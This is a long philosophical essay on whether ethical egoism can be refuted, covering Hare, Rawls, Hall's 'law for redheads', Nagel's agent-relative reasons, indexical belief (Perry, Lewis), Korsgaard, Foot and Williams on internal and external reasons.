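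Kalin's example shows that the egoist's beliefs and wishes are compatible, but the "ought" in chess is hypothetical. The opponent ought to move his bishop because he is trying to win, and the advice no longer applies if he would rather lose to cheer up a sick friend. So Kalin gives the egoist a consistent account of what it is rational for people to do. Whether it is also an account of what they *morally* ought to do depends on whether moral principles must be ones that people can put to each other when they disagree. The egoist may not care. Hobbes's Foole asked what reason he had to keep his covenants, and he would not have been troubled to hear that his answer didn't count as a moral one.

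### Hare and the fanatic

R. M. Hare's account of the word "ought", in *The Language of Morals* (1952) and *Freedom and Reason* (1963), challenges the egoist more strongly. He held that moral judgments are universalizable, so a person who makes a judgment about one case must make the same judgment about every case with the same universal properties. The principle behind the judgment therefore cannot contain singular terms, such as "Henry" or "me". Hare also held that moral judgments are prescriptive. Someone who sincerely says that creditors ought to imprison their debtors is telling creditors to do so, and he must be willing for them to do it in every similar case, including one in which he is the debtor.

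Hare adapted his main example from a parable in the Gospels. A owes money to B, and B owes money to C. The law allows creditors to imprison their debtors, and B is considering imprisoning A. If B says that he ought to, he has to accept that C ought to imprison him, and he doesn't want that. Hare thought it would make no difference if C did not exist, because B would still have to consider what should happen if he were in A's position, with A's wishes and debts. Schopenhauer's strong man therefore cannot escape Hare's test by pointing out that he will never need anyone's mercy.

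The ban on singular terms does not rule out universal egoism, which names no one. The egoist runs into difficulty only when he must accept his principle from every position. He must then prescribe that other people ruin him whenever it would benefit them, and few egoists would. An egoist might reply with Kalin's example of a chess player who thinks his opponent ought to make a move but does not prescribe it. Hare's argument therefore works only for people who use "ought" as he does. Hare also admitted that someone could avoid it by making no moral judgments.

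A fanatic accepts both of Hare's requirements and still reaches a terrible conclusion. Hare imagined a Nazi who believes that all Jews ought to be killed and then learns that he is of Jewish descent. Most Nazis would presumably try to avoid concluding that they should be killed, but a fanatic would say that he and his family should be killed too. Hare conceded in 1963 that his argument could not refute such a person, though he thought there were very few of them.

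The fanatic puts his ideal above everyone's interests, including his own, so he passes a test designed to expose special pleading. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), Hare argued that someone who fully imagined being each of the fanatic's victims would acquire preferences, as strong as theirs, about how he himself should be treated in their place. Together, these preferences would outweigh the fanatic's ideal. But this argument requires the fanatic to add up everyone's preferences, which demands more than being willing to accept his principle in each position.

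### Rawls's constraints

John Rawls thought it was a mistake to look for a contradiction in egoism. In section 23 of *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he lists five conditions that principles must meet if people are to use them to settle their claims on one another. The principles must be general, meaning that people can state them without names or "rigged definite descriptions", and universal in application, so that they hold for everyone. They must also be public, rank conflicting claims, and be final, with no higher standard to appeal to. Rawls then considers three forms of egoism.

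| Form of egoism | Principle | Condition that excludes it |
|---|---|---|
| First-person dictatorship | Everyone is to serve my interests | Generality |
| Free-riding | Everyone is to act justly except me, if I choose not to | Generality |
| General egoism | Everyone may pursue his own interests as he pleases | Ordering |

The dictator's principle can be universal in application, because everyone could obey it, including the dictator. It fails the condition of generality because it contains the word "my", which general egoism avoids. Rawls rejects general egoism because it does not rank competing claims. If two neighbours want the same field, it permits both to take it, and the stronger or more cunning one will get it.

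Rawls agreed that general egoism is neither inconsistent nor irrational. He thought the general egoist was declining to join the search for shared principles, not proposing bad ones. Under the condition of finality, Rawls says, the principles have already made proper allowance for each person's interests, so someone who dislikes the outcome cannot count his own interests a second time. Sidgwick's egoist would reject this condition, because he thinks self-interest keeps its authority even after everyone has agreed on what morality requires.

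### A law for redheads

A person may be able to write a rule that favours himself without using his name or the word "my". In *Ethics for Machines*, an essay on giving robots a conscience, J. Storrs Hall (2000) asks whether Kant would allow a universal law that everybody put the needs of "redheaded white males" first. The law contains no names and applies to everyone, and Hall thinks the word "universal" is too vague to settle whether Kant would allow it.

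Suppose a red-haired white man proposes this law for his own benefit. If he worries about sharing his privileges with so many others, he can limit the law to redheaded white males who are left-handed, play the bassoon and have a scar above each eyebrow. If he differs from everyone else in some way he can describe, he can find a description that fits only him. Everyone who obeys the law will then treat him exactly as they would if it had named him.

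Rawls's ban on rigged descriptions is aimed at this trick, but it is hard to say which descriptions are rigged. Fitting only one person is not enough, because "the sickest patient" does that, and Hall's original law favours its author even though it covers a great many people. Hare's ban on singular terms would exclude dates and places of birth, since these refer to particular times and places, but not the scars or the bassoon. The description is rigged because its author began with himself and searched for words that would fit, and this does not show in the wording. Rawls admitted that he was relying on an intuitive notion of generality. His real protection is the "veil of ignorance", behind which people have to choose principles without knowing anything particular about themselves, so they cannot tailor a law to, for example, the colour of their own hair.

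Kant could instead examine the maxim that the man actually holds. A borrower could try the same trick with the lying promise by describing his policy as lying to bald lenders on wet Tuesdays. Such lies would be too rare to destroy anyone's trust in promises, so the maxim would seem to pass. But if he would lie just as readily to a lender who has hair on a dry Wednesday, those details are not part of his maxim. According to *Herman on Mutual Aid (II)*, Herman similarly looks for the general policy behind a specific one, because people may refuse to give to charity for very different reasons.

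We can find the redhead's maxim by asking what he would do if his hair turned grey. If he would switch to campaigning for the grey-haired, his maxim is to support whatever law puts him first. That maxim fails Kant's test on the practical reading, because if everyone acted on it, each person would propose a different law in his own favour, and the redhead could not expect to get the priority he wants.

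This deals with the redhead's own case but not with the law he supports. A dark-haired man might support the same law because he sincerely believes that redheaded white men are superior. Red hair really is part of his maxim, and the maxim need not defeat his purpose if everyone else acts on it too. It is also hard to know what anyone's maxim is. The redhead may have persuaded himself that he cares about redheads in general, and if Kant is right about self-knowledge, he cannot be certain whether he does.

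Hare's requirement to judge from every position avoids some of these problems. The redhead has to ask whether he would accept the law if he were a dark-haired woman. If not, he has to withdraw it, no matter how many details he has added or why. But the dark-haired admirer of redheads, a milder version of Hare's fanatic, passes easily because he already supports a law that puts people like him last.

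Rawls can exclude the admirer's law by hiding the admirer's convictions from him as well as his hair colour, but the result then depends on how people choose when they know so little. Rawls has them choose the principles under which the worst position is best, so they would reject the law if it left those it disfavours worse off than anyone would be without it. Hall objects that this caution would make sense only if an enemy were going to assign them their places. He thinks chance assigns their places and that they should choose the principles with the highest expected value, though Rawls denies that they have any basis for estimating the chances.

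Hall's alternative could still allow the law. Suppose that one person in fifty is a redheaded white male, and that the law would make each of them better off by *g* and everyone else worse off by 1. Someone equally likely to be anyone has an expected gain of *g*/50 − 49/50, so he should vote for the law if *g* is greater than 49. He would not be favouring himself, since he does not know whether he is a redhead, but forty-nine people in fifty would still have to put up with a privilege based on hair colour.

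Judging from every position also requires a list of positions. Hall remarks that people who imagine choosing a society behind the veil of ignorance never worry that they might turn out to be one of its machines. The redhead could exploit the same kind of omission by agreeing to consider the law from every person's position, then claiming that only redheaded white males are persons in the relevant sense. The rigged description would now be in his account of who counts, and he could accept the law from every position on his list. Kant would reply that every rational being counts, but that is a claim about what gives someone moral standing, and the redhead can accept the requirement of universality without accepting that claim.

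## Reasons and the word "I", 1970–1996

### The free-agent variable

The redhead who wanted a law in his own favour had to find a description that fitted him and few other people. An egoist can save himself the trouble by using a variable. The American philosopher Thomas Nagel showed how in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), where he treats each person's reasons as instances of general principles. Two such principles are:

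- For every person *p* and act *A*, if *A* benefits *p*, then *p* has a reason to do *A*.
- For every person *p* and act *A*, if *A* relieves someone's pain, then *p* has a reason to do *A*.

Both principles apply to everyone without naming anyone. But in the principle about benefit, *p* also appears in the condition, so whether an act meets the condition depends on who the agent is. Nagel calls a *p* in that position a "free-agent variable", in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. It works like "himself" in "each patient should take it for himself". The condition about pain contains no such variable. If giving Ben the dose would relieve someone's pain, then Anna, Ben and the nurse all have a reason to give it to him.

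Nagel called reasons with a free agent-variable "subjective" and reasons without one "objective", though he did not think subjective reasons were unreal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy dates Parfit's terms, "agent-relative" and "agent-neutral", to his 1984 book, but Nagel was already using them, and crediting Parfit, in a 1979 lecture that is available online (Tanner Lectures on Human Values, 2024).

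### Prudence and solipsism

In 1970 Nagel wanted to show that nobody can rationally accept a purely subjective reason. He discussed prudence before altruism because he thought we relate to other people much as we relate to our own futures.

Suppose a man will have toothache on the 14th unless he sees a dentist today, the 7th. He feels no pain yet, but most people would agree that he has a reason to go. On Nagel's account, he can state this as a reason to prevent a toothache on the 14th, without mentioning the present. He then adds that today is the 7th, so that he knows when to act. Being a week away does not make the toothache matter less. If he thought that a pain gave him a reason only while he was feeling it, he would be treating the present as the only real time.

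Nagel then applies the same argument to persons. When Anna says "I have a reason to take the dose", she should be able to make the same judgment about herself as one person among many: "Anna has a reason to take the dose, and I am Anna". Her first judgment had some practical force, because in making it she accepted a justification for wanting the dose. Nagel argues that if the impersonal judgment is the same one, it must include that acceptance too. Anna must then think that Anna's recovery is worth wanting before she considers whether she is Anna.

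An egoist cannot do this. From the impersonal standpoint, he judges that Anna and Ben each have a reason to get the dose, but he has no reason to want either outcome until he finds out which of them he is. Nagel calls this practical solipsism. The egoist may fully believe that other people exist and feel pain, but the only judgments that move him are first-person judgments about himself.

*The Reasons We Can Share* (Korsgaard, 1993) illustrates the central idea with the question "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" A man who is tormenting a stranger has to imagine a stranger tormenting him. He would resent it, and in resenting it he would think that his dislike of the torment gave the tormentor a reason to stop. Since he would be just some person or other to the tormentor, he already believes that one person's suffering gives strangers a reason to act, and he has to apply this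 to his own victim. An egoist might reply that he would hate the torment without resenting it, as he would hate a storm.

### Sturgeon's objection and Nagel's retreat

In *Altruism, solipsism, and the objectivity of reasons* (1974), Nicholas Sturgeon attacked Nagel's argument. According to Thomas (2026), in *The Solipsism of Self-Interest*, Sturgeon showed how fragile a proof is when it rests on whether people can express judgments about reasons both personally and impersonally, and Nagel abandoned the argument as a result.

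The step from the personal to the impersonal judgment is open to attack. An egoist can say that he means the same thing by "Anna has a reason to take the dose" whether or not he is Anna. When he learns that he is Anna, he still judges that Anna is justified in taking it, but this judgment now bears on what he should do. Adrian Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, also thinks we need to re-examine Nagel's claim that impersonal judgments include accepting a justification for acting.

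Nagel later described agent-relative reasons much as this egoist would. In the Tanner Lectures on Human Values, he says that someone who thinks a thing has agent-relative value need want it only when he considers what follows for "the individual person he happens to be". His judgments about other people concern only what *they* should do or want, which Nagel would have called practical solipsism in 1970.

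In a postscript to the book, which Korsgaard quotes, Nagel conceded that he had shown only that every subjective reason has a corresponding objective one. He allowed that the subjective reason might keep "some independent force". Suppose Anna agrees that everyone has a reason to relieve her pain and Ben's, but counts her own pain a second time because it is hers. The original argument would have ruled this out. The weaker conclusion allows it, though it still implies that an egoist who ignores Ben's pain altogether is mistaken.

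By 1979 Nagel had also stopped trying to show that the egoist is inconsistent. Hume had imagined a man who would rather the world were destroyed than have his finger scratched. Nagel says that this man need not contradict himself, but that he is unreasonable, "to put it mildly". He asks his audience to look at human life from outside and try to deny that anyone has a reason to keep his hand off a hot stove. He expects them to fail, and he thinks it more plausible that everyone has some reason to want a pain to stop than that only the sufferer does. But Sidgwick's egoist can accept that people have a reason to keep their own hands off the stove and still deny that everyone has a reason to want the sufferer's pain to stop. Rachels (2002), in *Nagelian arguments against egoism*, examines several such arguments and calls egoism "wickedly hard to refute".

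In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Nagel accepted three kinds of agent-relative reasons: people's reasons to pursue their own projects, to look after their families and others close to them, and not to lie, betray trust or kill even when doing so would have better results. For example, a man who wants to climb Kilimanjaro may have a good reason to climb it, though nobody else has a reason to help him.

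Nagel treated the climber's pain differently from his ambition. He thought everyone has a reason to care about other people's pain, basic needs and freedom, because each person is the right judge of what living his own life is like. But nobody has the authority to decide what is good for the rest of the world merely by wanting it. Korsgaard imagines someone who wants a statue of herself to stand on campus after her death. If her wish alone gave everyone a reason to keep the statue there, she would still be controlling how the campus looks after she died. The climber may therefore give his own project more weight than a stranger's, and Nagel no longer thought this had to be a mistake.

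### The messy shopper and the two gods

Even someone with no special concern for himself has to know who he is to act. In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, Perry (1979) describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket to find the shopper with the torn sack. The trail got thicker with each trip round the counter, and he eventually realised that the sack was in his own cart. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped following the trail only when he came to believe "*I* am making a mess".

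Perry argues that no name or description can replace the word "I" in this explanation. If he had come to believe that John Perry was making a mess, he would have stopped only if he also believed that he was John Perry. The same is true of "now". A professor knows all morning that a meeting starts at noon, but sits in his office until he realises that it is noon now.

Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, imagines two gods who know every impersonal fact about their world, meaning every fact that does not depend on who is thinking it. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which god he is. Since they already know all the impersonal facts, Lewis concludes that some knowledge is of another kind. On his account, if the god on the tallest mountain found out where he lived, he would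 ascribe to himself the property of living there.

Suppose both gods also know that the god on the coldest mountain has promised to stop at noon. Each then knows that the god on the coldest mountain ought to stop, but neither knows whether he himself ought to.

The two gods face the same difficulty under an agent-neutral principle. If both want to feed the hungry, only the one with the manna can do so by carrying on, and neither knows whether he is that god. So learning who he is can move a person to act even if he is not a solipsist in Nagel's sense. But a god who wants to feed the hungry knows what he wants and only has to find out what he can do about it, while an egoistic god who did not know which god he was would also not know whose comfort he had reason to promote. Nagel was right that egoists depend on self-locating beliefs in this extra way, but he needed another argument to show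 that they are wrong to do so.

Thomas imagines an impersonal being who knows everything about everyone's experience and controls what everyone does. This being has no reason to make person A favour A over B. Thomas argues that if it then entered A's mind and became A, it would learn nothing, since it already knew that A feels like A, and would therefore gain no reason to favour A.

If Lewis is right about the gods, one can learn which person one is. Thomas could accept this and still deny that such knowledge makes A's happiness matter more, but an egoist will not agree. The imagined being also starts without any interests, so we should expect it to have no reason to favour anyone.

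### Acting without the word "I"

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever challenged Perry and Lewis in *The Inessential Indexical* (2013). They restated their case in *Action Without the First Person Perspective* (2017), using the example of François, who ducks under a table to avoid a bullet. The usual explanation is that François believes *he* is about to be shot and wants not to be. Cappelen and Dever think it is enough that he believes François is about to be shot, wants François not to be shot, and believes François will be safe if François ducks.

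To explain why François ducks and somebody else with the same beliefs and desires does not, Cappelen and Dever suggest that each agent has an inventory of actions he can perform. When one of his intentions matches an action in the inventory, he performs it, and otherwise the intention produces no action. They offer the model as one way an agent could act without thinking of himself as "I", not as an account of how people really work.

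Tomis Kapitan reviewed Cappelen and Dever's *The Inessential Indexical* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*. He agrees that first-person thoughts need not enter into the explanation of every action, but objects that their inventory of the actions open to an agent does not explain deliberation. When Margo is deciding whether to play tennis, her inventory already contains several things she could do, and she finally intends that *she herself* should play. Cappelen and Dever also treat Lewis's case of the two gods as an ordinary puzzle, like someone's failure to realise that two names belong to the same man. Torre and Weber, in *De Se Puzzles and Frege Puzzles*, reply that objective information can settle an ordinary puzzle but cannot settle, for either god, which of the two he is.

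Kapitan's objection is persuasive for creatures who deliberate as people do, but it may not apply to every possible agent. If François can act without first-person thoughts, he is still not impartial, because he puts François first by name, as in the rule "give it to Anna". He has no self-indexed objective, since he wants François to survive but not *because he is François*. An agent could therefore do without the word "I" and still favour the person that word would refer to.

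### "I promised, so I must pay"

An agent can also refer to himself without favouring himself. Suppose Ben has borrowed fifty pounds from Anna and promised to repay her on Friday. He might reason as follows:

1. For every person *p* and act *A*, if *p* has promised to do *A*, then *p* has a reason to do *A*.
2. Ben promised to pay Anna fifty pounds on Friday.
3. I am Ben, and today is Friday.
4. So I have a reason to pay Anna fifty pounds today.

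Step 1 contains a free-agent variable, and step 3 contains two self-locating beliefs. If Ben lost his memory and read about the loan in Anna's diary, he could accept the first two steps and do nothing, like Perry's professor. But once he learns he is Ben, he has a reason to hand over fifty pounds. None of the four steps gives any weight to Ben's interests.

If we set aside Cappelen and Dever's doubts, three principles compare as follows.

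| Principle | Free-agent variable? | Must the agent know who he is? | Extra weight for his own interests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do what benefits you | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Keep your promises | Yes | Yes | No |
| Relieve the worst pain | No | Yes | No |

Ben may have adopted the principle about promises because he wants people to keep lending him money. His determining ground would then be self-interest, but he could not have discovered this by looking for the variable.

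Kant's duties seem to have the same form as Ben's. Kant tells each person not to lie, rather than to minimize the total number of lies. Korsgaard illustrates the difference by imagining a theory on which keeping promises is the only thing of value and everyone has the same reason to promote it. On this theory, Ben should break his own promise if doing so would get five other people to keep theirs. Kant would forbid this, just as he would forbid a man to lie to a murderer to save a friend. In Kant's ethics, the fact that a lie would be *mine* affects what I ought to do.

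Kant gives an even clearer example in the *Metaphysics of Morals*, where he says that each person has a duty to pursue his own perfection and other people's happiness. A third party must know who the agent is to tell whose perfection and whose happiness this means. Yet the principle gives the agent's happiness no priority. Kant can therefore refer to the agent while excluding self-interest.

A critic might say that Ben is selfish in another way if he keeps his own promise and lets five others go unkept, because he seems to care more about his clean record than about the five people who lose by it. That may be true of some people who refuse to break a promise. But Ben may keep his because Anna has a claim to the money, and he may think any of the other five should do the same in his place, even if he were the one who lost by it. He is then taking special responsibility for what he does without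 counting his own interests more than anyone else's.

Nagel still found such duties puzzling. He asked how there could be a reason not to twist someone's arm that was not equally a reason to stop somebody else from twisting it. In his example, you can save a life only by twisting a child's arm until he screams, so that his reluctant grandmother will help. You would have to aim at the child's pain and twist harder if he did not scream enough. Nagel thinks this aim makes the act terrible from your point of view, even if the result would be better overall.

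Korsgaard instead locates the wrong in treating the child as a mere means. She tests this with Bernard Williams's story of Jim, a traveller who comes upon soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. The soldiers' captain offers Jim a deal: if Jim shoots one captive, the other nineteen will go free. Korsgaard thinks it matters what the captives want. If one steps forward, asks Jim to shoot him and forgives Jim in advance, then, roughly speaking, Jim no longer treats him as a mere means. Jim would still be aiming at the man's death, so Nagel's account does not explain why the man's consent should help.

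### Reasons that people can share

Korsgaard then argues that duties of this kind cannot be agent-relative. If Ben's reason to repay Anna belonged only to Ben, Anna could point out that he was irrational to keep the money, but she would have no more right to complain than if he had given up climbing Kilimanjaro. He could tell her it was none of her business. Since it plainly is her business, Korsgaard concludes that they share the reason.

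This is a good objection to Nagel, but it does not remove the free agent-variable. We can say that for all persons *p* and *q*, if *p* has promised *q* to do *A*, then *p* has a reason to do *A* and *q* may demand that *p* do it. This principle still refers to the agent and also gives the other person a claim on him. Korsgaard treats an agent-relative reason as its owner's private property, but a formal reference to the agent does not make a reason private.

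Korsgaard's own view is that values are "intersubjective", meaning that they arise between people who recognise one another as persons and do not exist independently of everyone. She thinks we should help others pursue their ends out of respect for *them*, even if we would not have chosen those ends ourselves. A mountaineer can explain what she sees in climbing, such as wider views and the challenge of overcoming fear, and people who would rather stay at home can understand her. Korsgaard does not infer that everyone must promote everyone's ambitions. She also denies that we can add up values across different people, so her view does not require us to produce as much satisfaction as possible.

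Korsgaard applies this to her own ambition to write a book on Kant's ethics that every ethics class will require. She thinks that somebody should write a book that good, and she wants to be the one who does. Her wish to be the author may get her through a lot of hard work. But if it were a reason, she argues, she would also have a reason to prevent other Kant scholars from writing their books, and nobody thinks that she has. Her argument does not rule out such reasons. A runner who wants to win has a reason to train harder, but he may think that respect for his rivals forbids him to trip them. Korsgaard's example shows that we limit the weight people may give to their own success, but it does not show that they may give it none.

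In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Korsgaard tried to show that reasons are inherently public. She borrowed Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument against a language that only one person could understand. A speaker must be able to use a word wrongly, but if only his own impression counted, whatever seemed right to him would be right. Korsgaard argued that reasons also set a standard that people can fail to meet, so they cannot be private either. She added that we can hardly help hearing other people's words as words. If a woman calls a man's name in the street, he can walk on, but he will be ignoring her and not just a noise.

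But a reason can be private in two ways: only its owner can understand it, or it gives only its owner something to do. Wittgenstein's argument counts at most against the first kind. Other people can understand the egoist's principle that people have reason to do what benefits them. Ben can apply it to Anna, and can even correct her if she has misread the label and the dose would do her no good, without having any reason to help her get it. He can also understand her when she asks for his help and still not count her need as a reason to give it. Hume's knave understands other people's reasons as well as anyone does, and uses that understanding to cheat them. Korsgaard needs to show that Ben must count Anna's need as a reason, and a theory of meaning does not seem to be enough to show this.

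## Can a reason move an agent without a desire? 1972–2006

Korsgaard wanted to show that Ben must count Anna's need as a reason to help her. Kant would say that Ben has this reason even if he cares neither about Anna nor about anything that helping her would bring him. The English philosopher Philippa Foot, in *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972), doubted that anyone had shown this. She observed that many philosophers had given up Kant's attempt to derive duties from the mere form of law, but nearly all of them still assumed that moral judgments could not be hypothetical imperatives.

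### The "should" of etiquette

If we tell a traveller that he should take a certain train and then learn that he isn't going home after all, we take the advice back, but we don't take back a moral judgment when someone tells us he has no interest in doing the right thing. Foot agrees with Kant about this difference, but she points out that rules of etiquette are like moral judgments in this respect. The rule that a third-person invitation should be answered in the third person applies even to someone who thinks it is nonsense. A club secretary who has told a member not to bring ladies into the smoking room will not take this back on hearing that the member is resigning tomorrow.

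We accept that a man who ignores etiquette is rude but may have no reason to care. Kant's defenders have to claim that moral considerations, unlike etiquette, necessarily give everyone a reason to act. Foot thinks they repeat this claim more often than they explain it. In her view, we can convict the amoral man of "villainy but not of inconsistency", because he does not contradict himself by breaking a rule he never accepted, or by wanting other people not to do to him what he plans to do to them. Nor does he have to be irrational, since Foot thinks irrational people defeat their own purposes, and a villain may achieve all of his.

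Foot also suspects that the special "must" of morality is only a feeling. It differs from the "must" that applies to a nurse, who must make her rounds because she has accepted a job she could give up, or to a man with a bad cold, who must stay in bed or get worse. Foot suggests that strict teaching leaves people feeling unable to escape morality, much as someone can feel that he is falling when he is not moving.

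Foot's argument is strongest against philosophers who kept Kant's conclusion without his derivation of the moral law. Kant based the law's authority on freedom, and she does not examine that argument.

### Volunteers for justice

Foot thinks, like Butler, that a man can care about other people's suffering and want "quite simply, their good". Her readers might worry that people who accept morality only because of what they want will always have an ulterior motive, but she traces this worry to Kant's view that everyone who does not act for the sake of the law acts for pleasure. A charitable act aims to help others, so it does not help them merely by chance, as an honest act might help a man's career.

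Foot finds justice harder to explain than charity, because it has no single end. But a man may act justly because he loves truth and liberty and wants everyone to receive a certain minimum of respect. Even when he cannot see that an honest act will do any good, he may want to live openly with his neighbours. Such a man would return the deposit that nobody could prove, at a loss to himself. Foot excludes anyone who accepts morality only as a branch of self-interest, or who is charitable only when he feels like it. The wants she has in mind include lasting commitments. For example, someone who wants to be a respectable philosopher should get up and work even on mornings when he doesn't feel like it.

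A Kantian will ask what happens if this man stops caring. Foot replies that it is still correct to say he ought to care, but that this gives him no reason to. She compares moral people with the citizens of Leningrad during the German siege, who were not troubled by the thought that only their neighbours' devotion, which might have failed, protected them from the enemy. Hobbes would have added that cities under siege also punish deserters. Foot would like people to see themselves as "volunteers banded together to fight for liberty and justice". Kant had used the same word to reproach people who thought themselves above duty.

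### Foot changes her mind

In *The Grammar of Goodness* (Voorhoeve 2009), a conversation from 2002, Foot says that she had been "brash enough" to make reasons depend on desires. She credits the philosopher Warren Quinn with changing her mind by asking why practical rationality would matter so much if it could be rational to do despicable things. Philosophers usually began with a theory of rationality, such as the view that it is rational to get as much as possible of what one wants, and then struggled to show that great self-sacrifice could be rational. Foot came to think that they should instead reject any theory on which despicable acts could be rational.

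Foot worked out an alternative in *Natural Goodness* (2001). We judge plants and animals by what their species needs for its way of life. A peacock needs a colourful tail to get a mate, so a dull tail is a defect, while a blue tit without its blue patch is merely odd. Human beings need courage, temperance and the ability to bind one another by promises, so she also counts injustice as a natural defect, one of the will.

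Foot presses Voorhoeve with the case of a young smoker who cares about being well dressed at forty but not about being healthy at forty. Most of us would call him silly. If his indifference is a failure of reason, then some reasons do not depend on what a person cares about. Foot doubts that anyone can justify counting prudence among these reasons but not justice and charity. This is a good argument against people who think prudence is obviously rational and morality optional, but it has no force against someone who says the smoker has no reason to stop.

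Hume's knave also has some room to resist Foot's appeal to what human beings need. People in general need to be able to rely on promises, but he does well when other people keep theirs. He could admit that he is a defective human being and ask why that should bother him. Foot answers that once someone has recognised what practical rationality requires, it makes no sense to ask for a further reason to do it.

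### Petrol and gin

Bernard Williams was prepared to say that some people have no reason to look after themselves. *Internal and external reasons* (1979) distinguishes two readings of the statement that a person has a reason to do something. On the internal reading, the statement is true only if the act would serve one of the person's motives, but on the external reading it can be true whatever those motives are.

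Williams imagines a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes that a bottle of petrol contains gin. If he mixes the petrol with tonic and drinks it, his desire and belief explain what he did, and he acted rationally given that belief. But it would be odd to say that he had a reason to drink petrol. Williams concludes that a desire gives no reason if it rests on a false belief, or if the agent is wrong in thinking that the act would satisfy it. A person can also have a reason without knowing it. Ben, who wants to get well, has a reason to take the dose even if he doesn't know that it would cure him.

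On this account, what someone has reason to do is what he could come to be motivated to do by deliberating soundly from the motives he already has. Besides finding means to ends, deliberation can include working out how to fit two plans into one day, deciding which of two conflicting aims matters more, or settling what would count as an entertaining evening. If he vividly imagines what he wants, he may stop wanting it. Williams thought that no sharp line separates this kind of thinking from inspiration or even conversion.

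The motives he has in mind include loyalties, emotional reactions and values, and he hopes some of them will not be egoistic. For example, a person with a sense of fairness may contribute to a public good even though their own contribution will make no difference. They reason that somebody has to contribute, and that there is "no reason to omit any particular body, so everybody". This reasoning is close to Kant's universalization test, but it gives them a reason only because they already care about fairness.

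Williams also allows that a man may need medicine and have no desire to take it. If his indifference does not rest on a false belief, and he could not reason from anything else he cares about to a motive for taking the medicine, he has no internal reason to take it. Williams stresses that we would seldom know all this about anyone. The case shows that whether reasons depend on desire and whether they depend on self-interest are separate questions, and philosophers have held all four combinations of answers.

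| Position | Does every reason depend on the agent's motives? | Does every reason serve the agent's interests? |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbes's Foole | Yes | Yes |
| Foot in 1972, and Williams | Yes | No |
| An egoist who thinks people should pursue their own good whether or not they want to | No | Yes |
| Kant | No | No |

Williams takes his example of an external reason from a story by Henry James. Owen Wingrave's family tell him that he must join the army because his male ancestors were all soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and nothing he cares about would lead him to enlist. His family do not withdraw the claim when they learn this. Williams argues against them roughly as follows:

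1. If something is a reason, someone must be able to act for that reason, so it must be able to explain an action.
2. Only something that motivates an agent can explain what he intentionally does.
3. An external reason applies to Owen even though he has no motive to enlist, so he could act on it only by coming to believe in it and acquiring a new motive.
4. He must acquire this motive by deliberating correctly, because rousing speeches from his family could also produce it.
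5. He can deliberate only from motives he already has. If they would lead him to enlist, then he had an internal reason all along.

Williams therefore thinks people who accuse Owen of irrationality are bluffing. He thinks we can still criticize people who ignore morality in other ways, for example by calling them cruel or selfish. "The trouble with the egoistic person is not characteristically irrationality", he writes. He adds that he has not settled the status of the categorical imperative, since an external reason need not concern morality and an "ought" may not be the same as a reason.

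### Korsgaard's reply and what it leaves to explain

Korsgaard answered Williams in "Skepticism about Practical Reason" (1986), which Russell explains and criticises in *Practical Reason and Motivational Scepticism*. She distinguishes doubts about whether reason alone can tell us what to do from doubts about whether it can move us to do it. She accepts that a reason must be able to motivate people, but only so far as they are rational. A man overcome by rage or grief may fail to take an obvious and easy means to something he wants. Hume would have to say that the man did not really want it, or wanted something else more. Korsgaard thinks that he may simply be irrational and that he still has a reason to take the means.

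She then objects to the fifth step of Williams's argument, where he assumes that people deliberate only from their ends and desires. Every rational being might also have a capacity to be moved by what pure reason requires. If so, the knave would have an internal reason to be honest, and feeling no pull towards honesty would be a failure of rationality. Williams's condition rules out Kant's view only if we already assume that pure reason cannot move anyone.

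This seems right, but Owen's family could argue the same way, claiming that every rational being has a capacity to be moved by family honour, and we would ask them to prove it. Likewise, after Korsgaard's reply, Kantians still have to show that there are requirements of pure reason, and that a person unmoved by them is less than fully rational. Kant's derivation would have to establish that there are such requirements, and critics from Schopenhauer to Foot doubted that it did.

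Russell thinks that Kantians also have to explain *how* pure reason moves anyone. Korsgaard cites grief or illness to explain why reasons fail to move some people, but when reasons succeed, she thinks it is enough to say that the person is rational. She compares this to belief, where someone who follows a sound argument accepts its conclusion and we do not look for a special mechanism to explain why. Russell objects that beliefs do not by themselves set a body in motion. He compares reasons to a flame held to wood. If the wood will not catch fire, we may find that it is damp, but we can also ask why dry wood burns.

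Korsgaard partly answers the Humean by pointing out that a creature could work out the means to its ends and not be moved to take them. So the Humean also relies on a step from thought to action, which he usually treats as basic. But we constantly see people take the means to what they want, whereas Kant admitted that experience could not supply one certain example of an act done purely from duty, and that he could not explain how a mere thought produces the feeling of respect.

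### One thought too many

Williams also objected to what people would be like if they lived as Kant thought they should. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* describes much of his work as an attempt to see how moral theory could avoid alienating people from their deepest values and projects. He thought such alienation threatened their integrity. In 1973 he argued that utilitarians cannot be fully committed to any project, because they must be ready to drop it whenever doing so would produce more good. In "Persons, Character and Morality" (1976), he extended the objection to Kantians. Impartial morality might demand that a man give up the attachment that makes him want to go on living, and Williams thought it could be unreasonable for him to comply.

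In the same essay, Williams discusses a man who can save only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. A philosopher might justify saving her by saying that it is permissible to save one's wife in such situations. Williams replies that a husband who thought this would have "one thought too many". His wife might hope that he would save her simply because she was his wife. The husband's reason is agent-relative, but it need not be selfish, since he may die trying to save her.

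Barbara Herman and Marcia Baron answer on Kant's behalf that the husband can go into the water out of love rather than duty. Duty can act as a limiting condition, so that he would not go in if it were wrong. Herman shows why this condition matters with the example of someone who sees a stranger struggling late at night with a heavy package at the back door of an art museum. A person moved by sympathy alone would help him carry it, and might be helping a thief. A good person may also act from sympathy, but she will stop if she sees that she is helping with a burglary.

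The husband can therefore dive in thinking only of his wife. His commitment to morality would show in what he refused to do for her, such as throwing a child out of the lifeboat to make room. Baron similarly thinks that the motive of duty mainly governs a person's conduct as a whole and need not be in her mind each time she acts. This fits Kant's view in the *Religion* that a good person keeps his other incentives and ranks the moral law above them. Herman can also agree that the rescue lacks moral worth in Kant's special sense without finding anything wrong with it.

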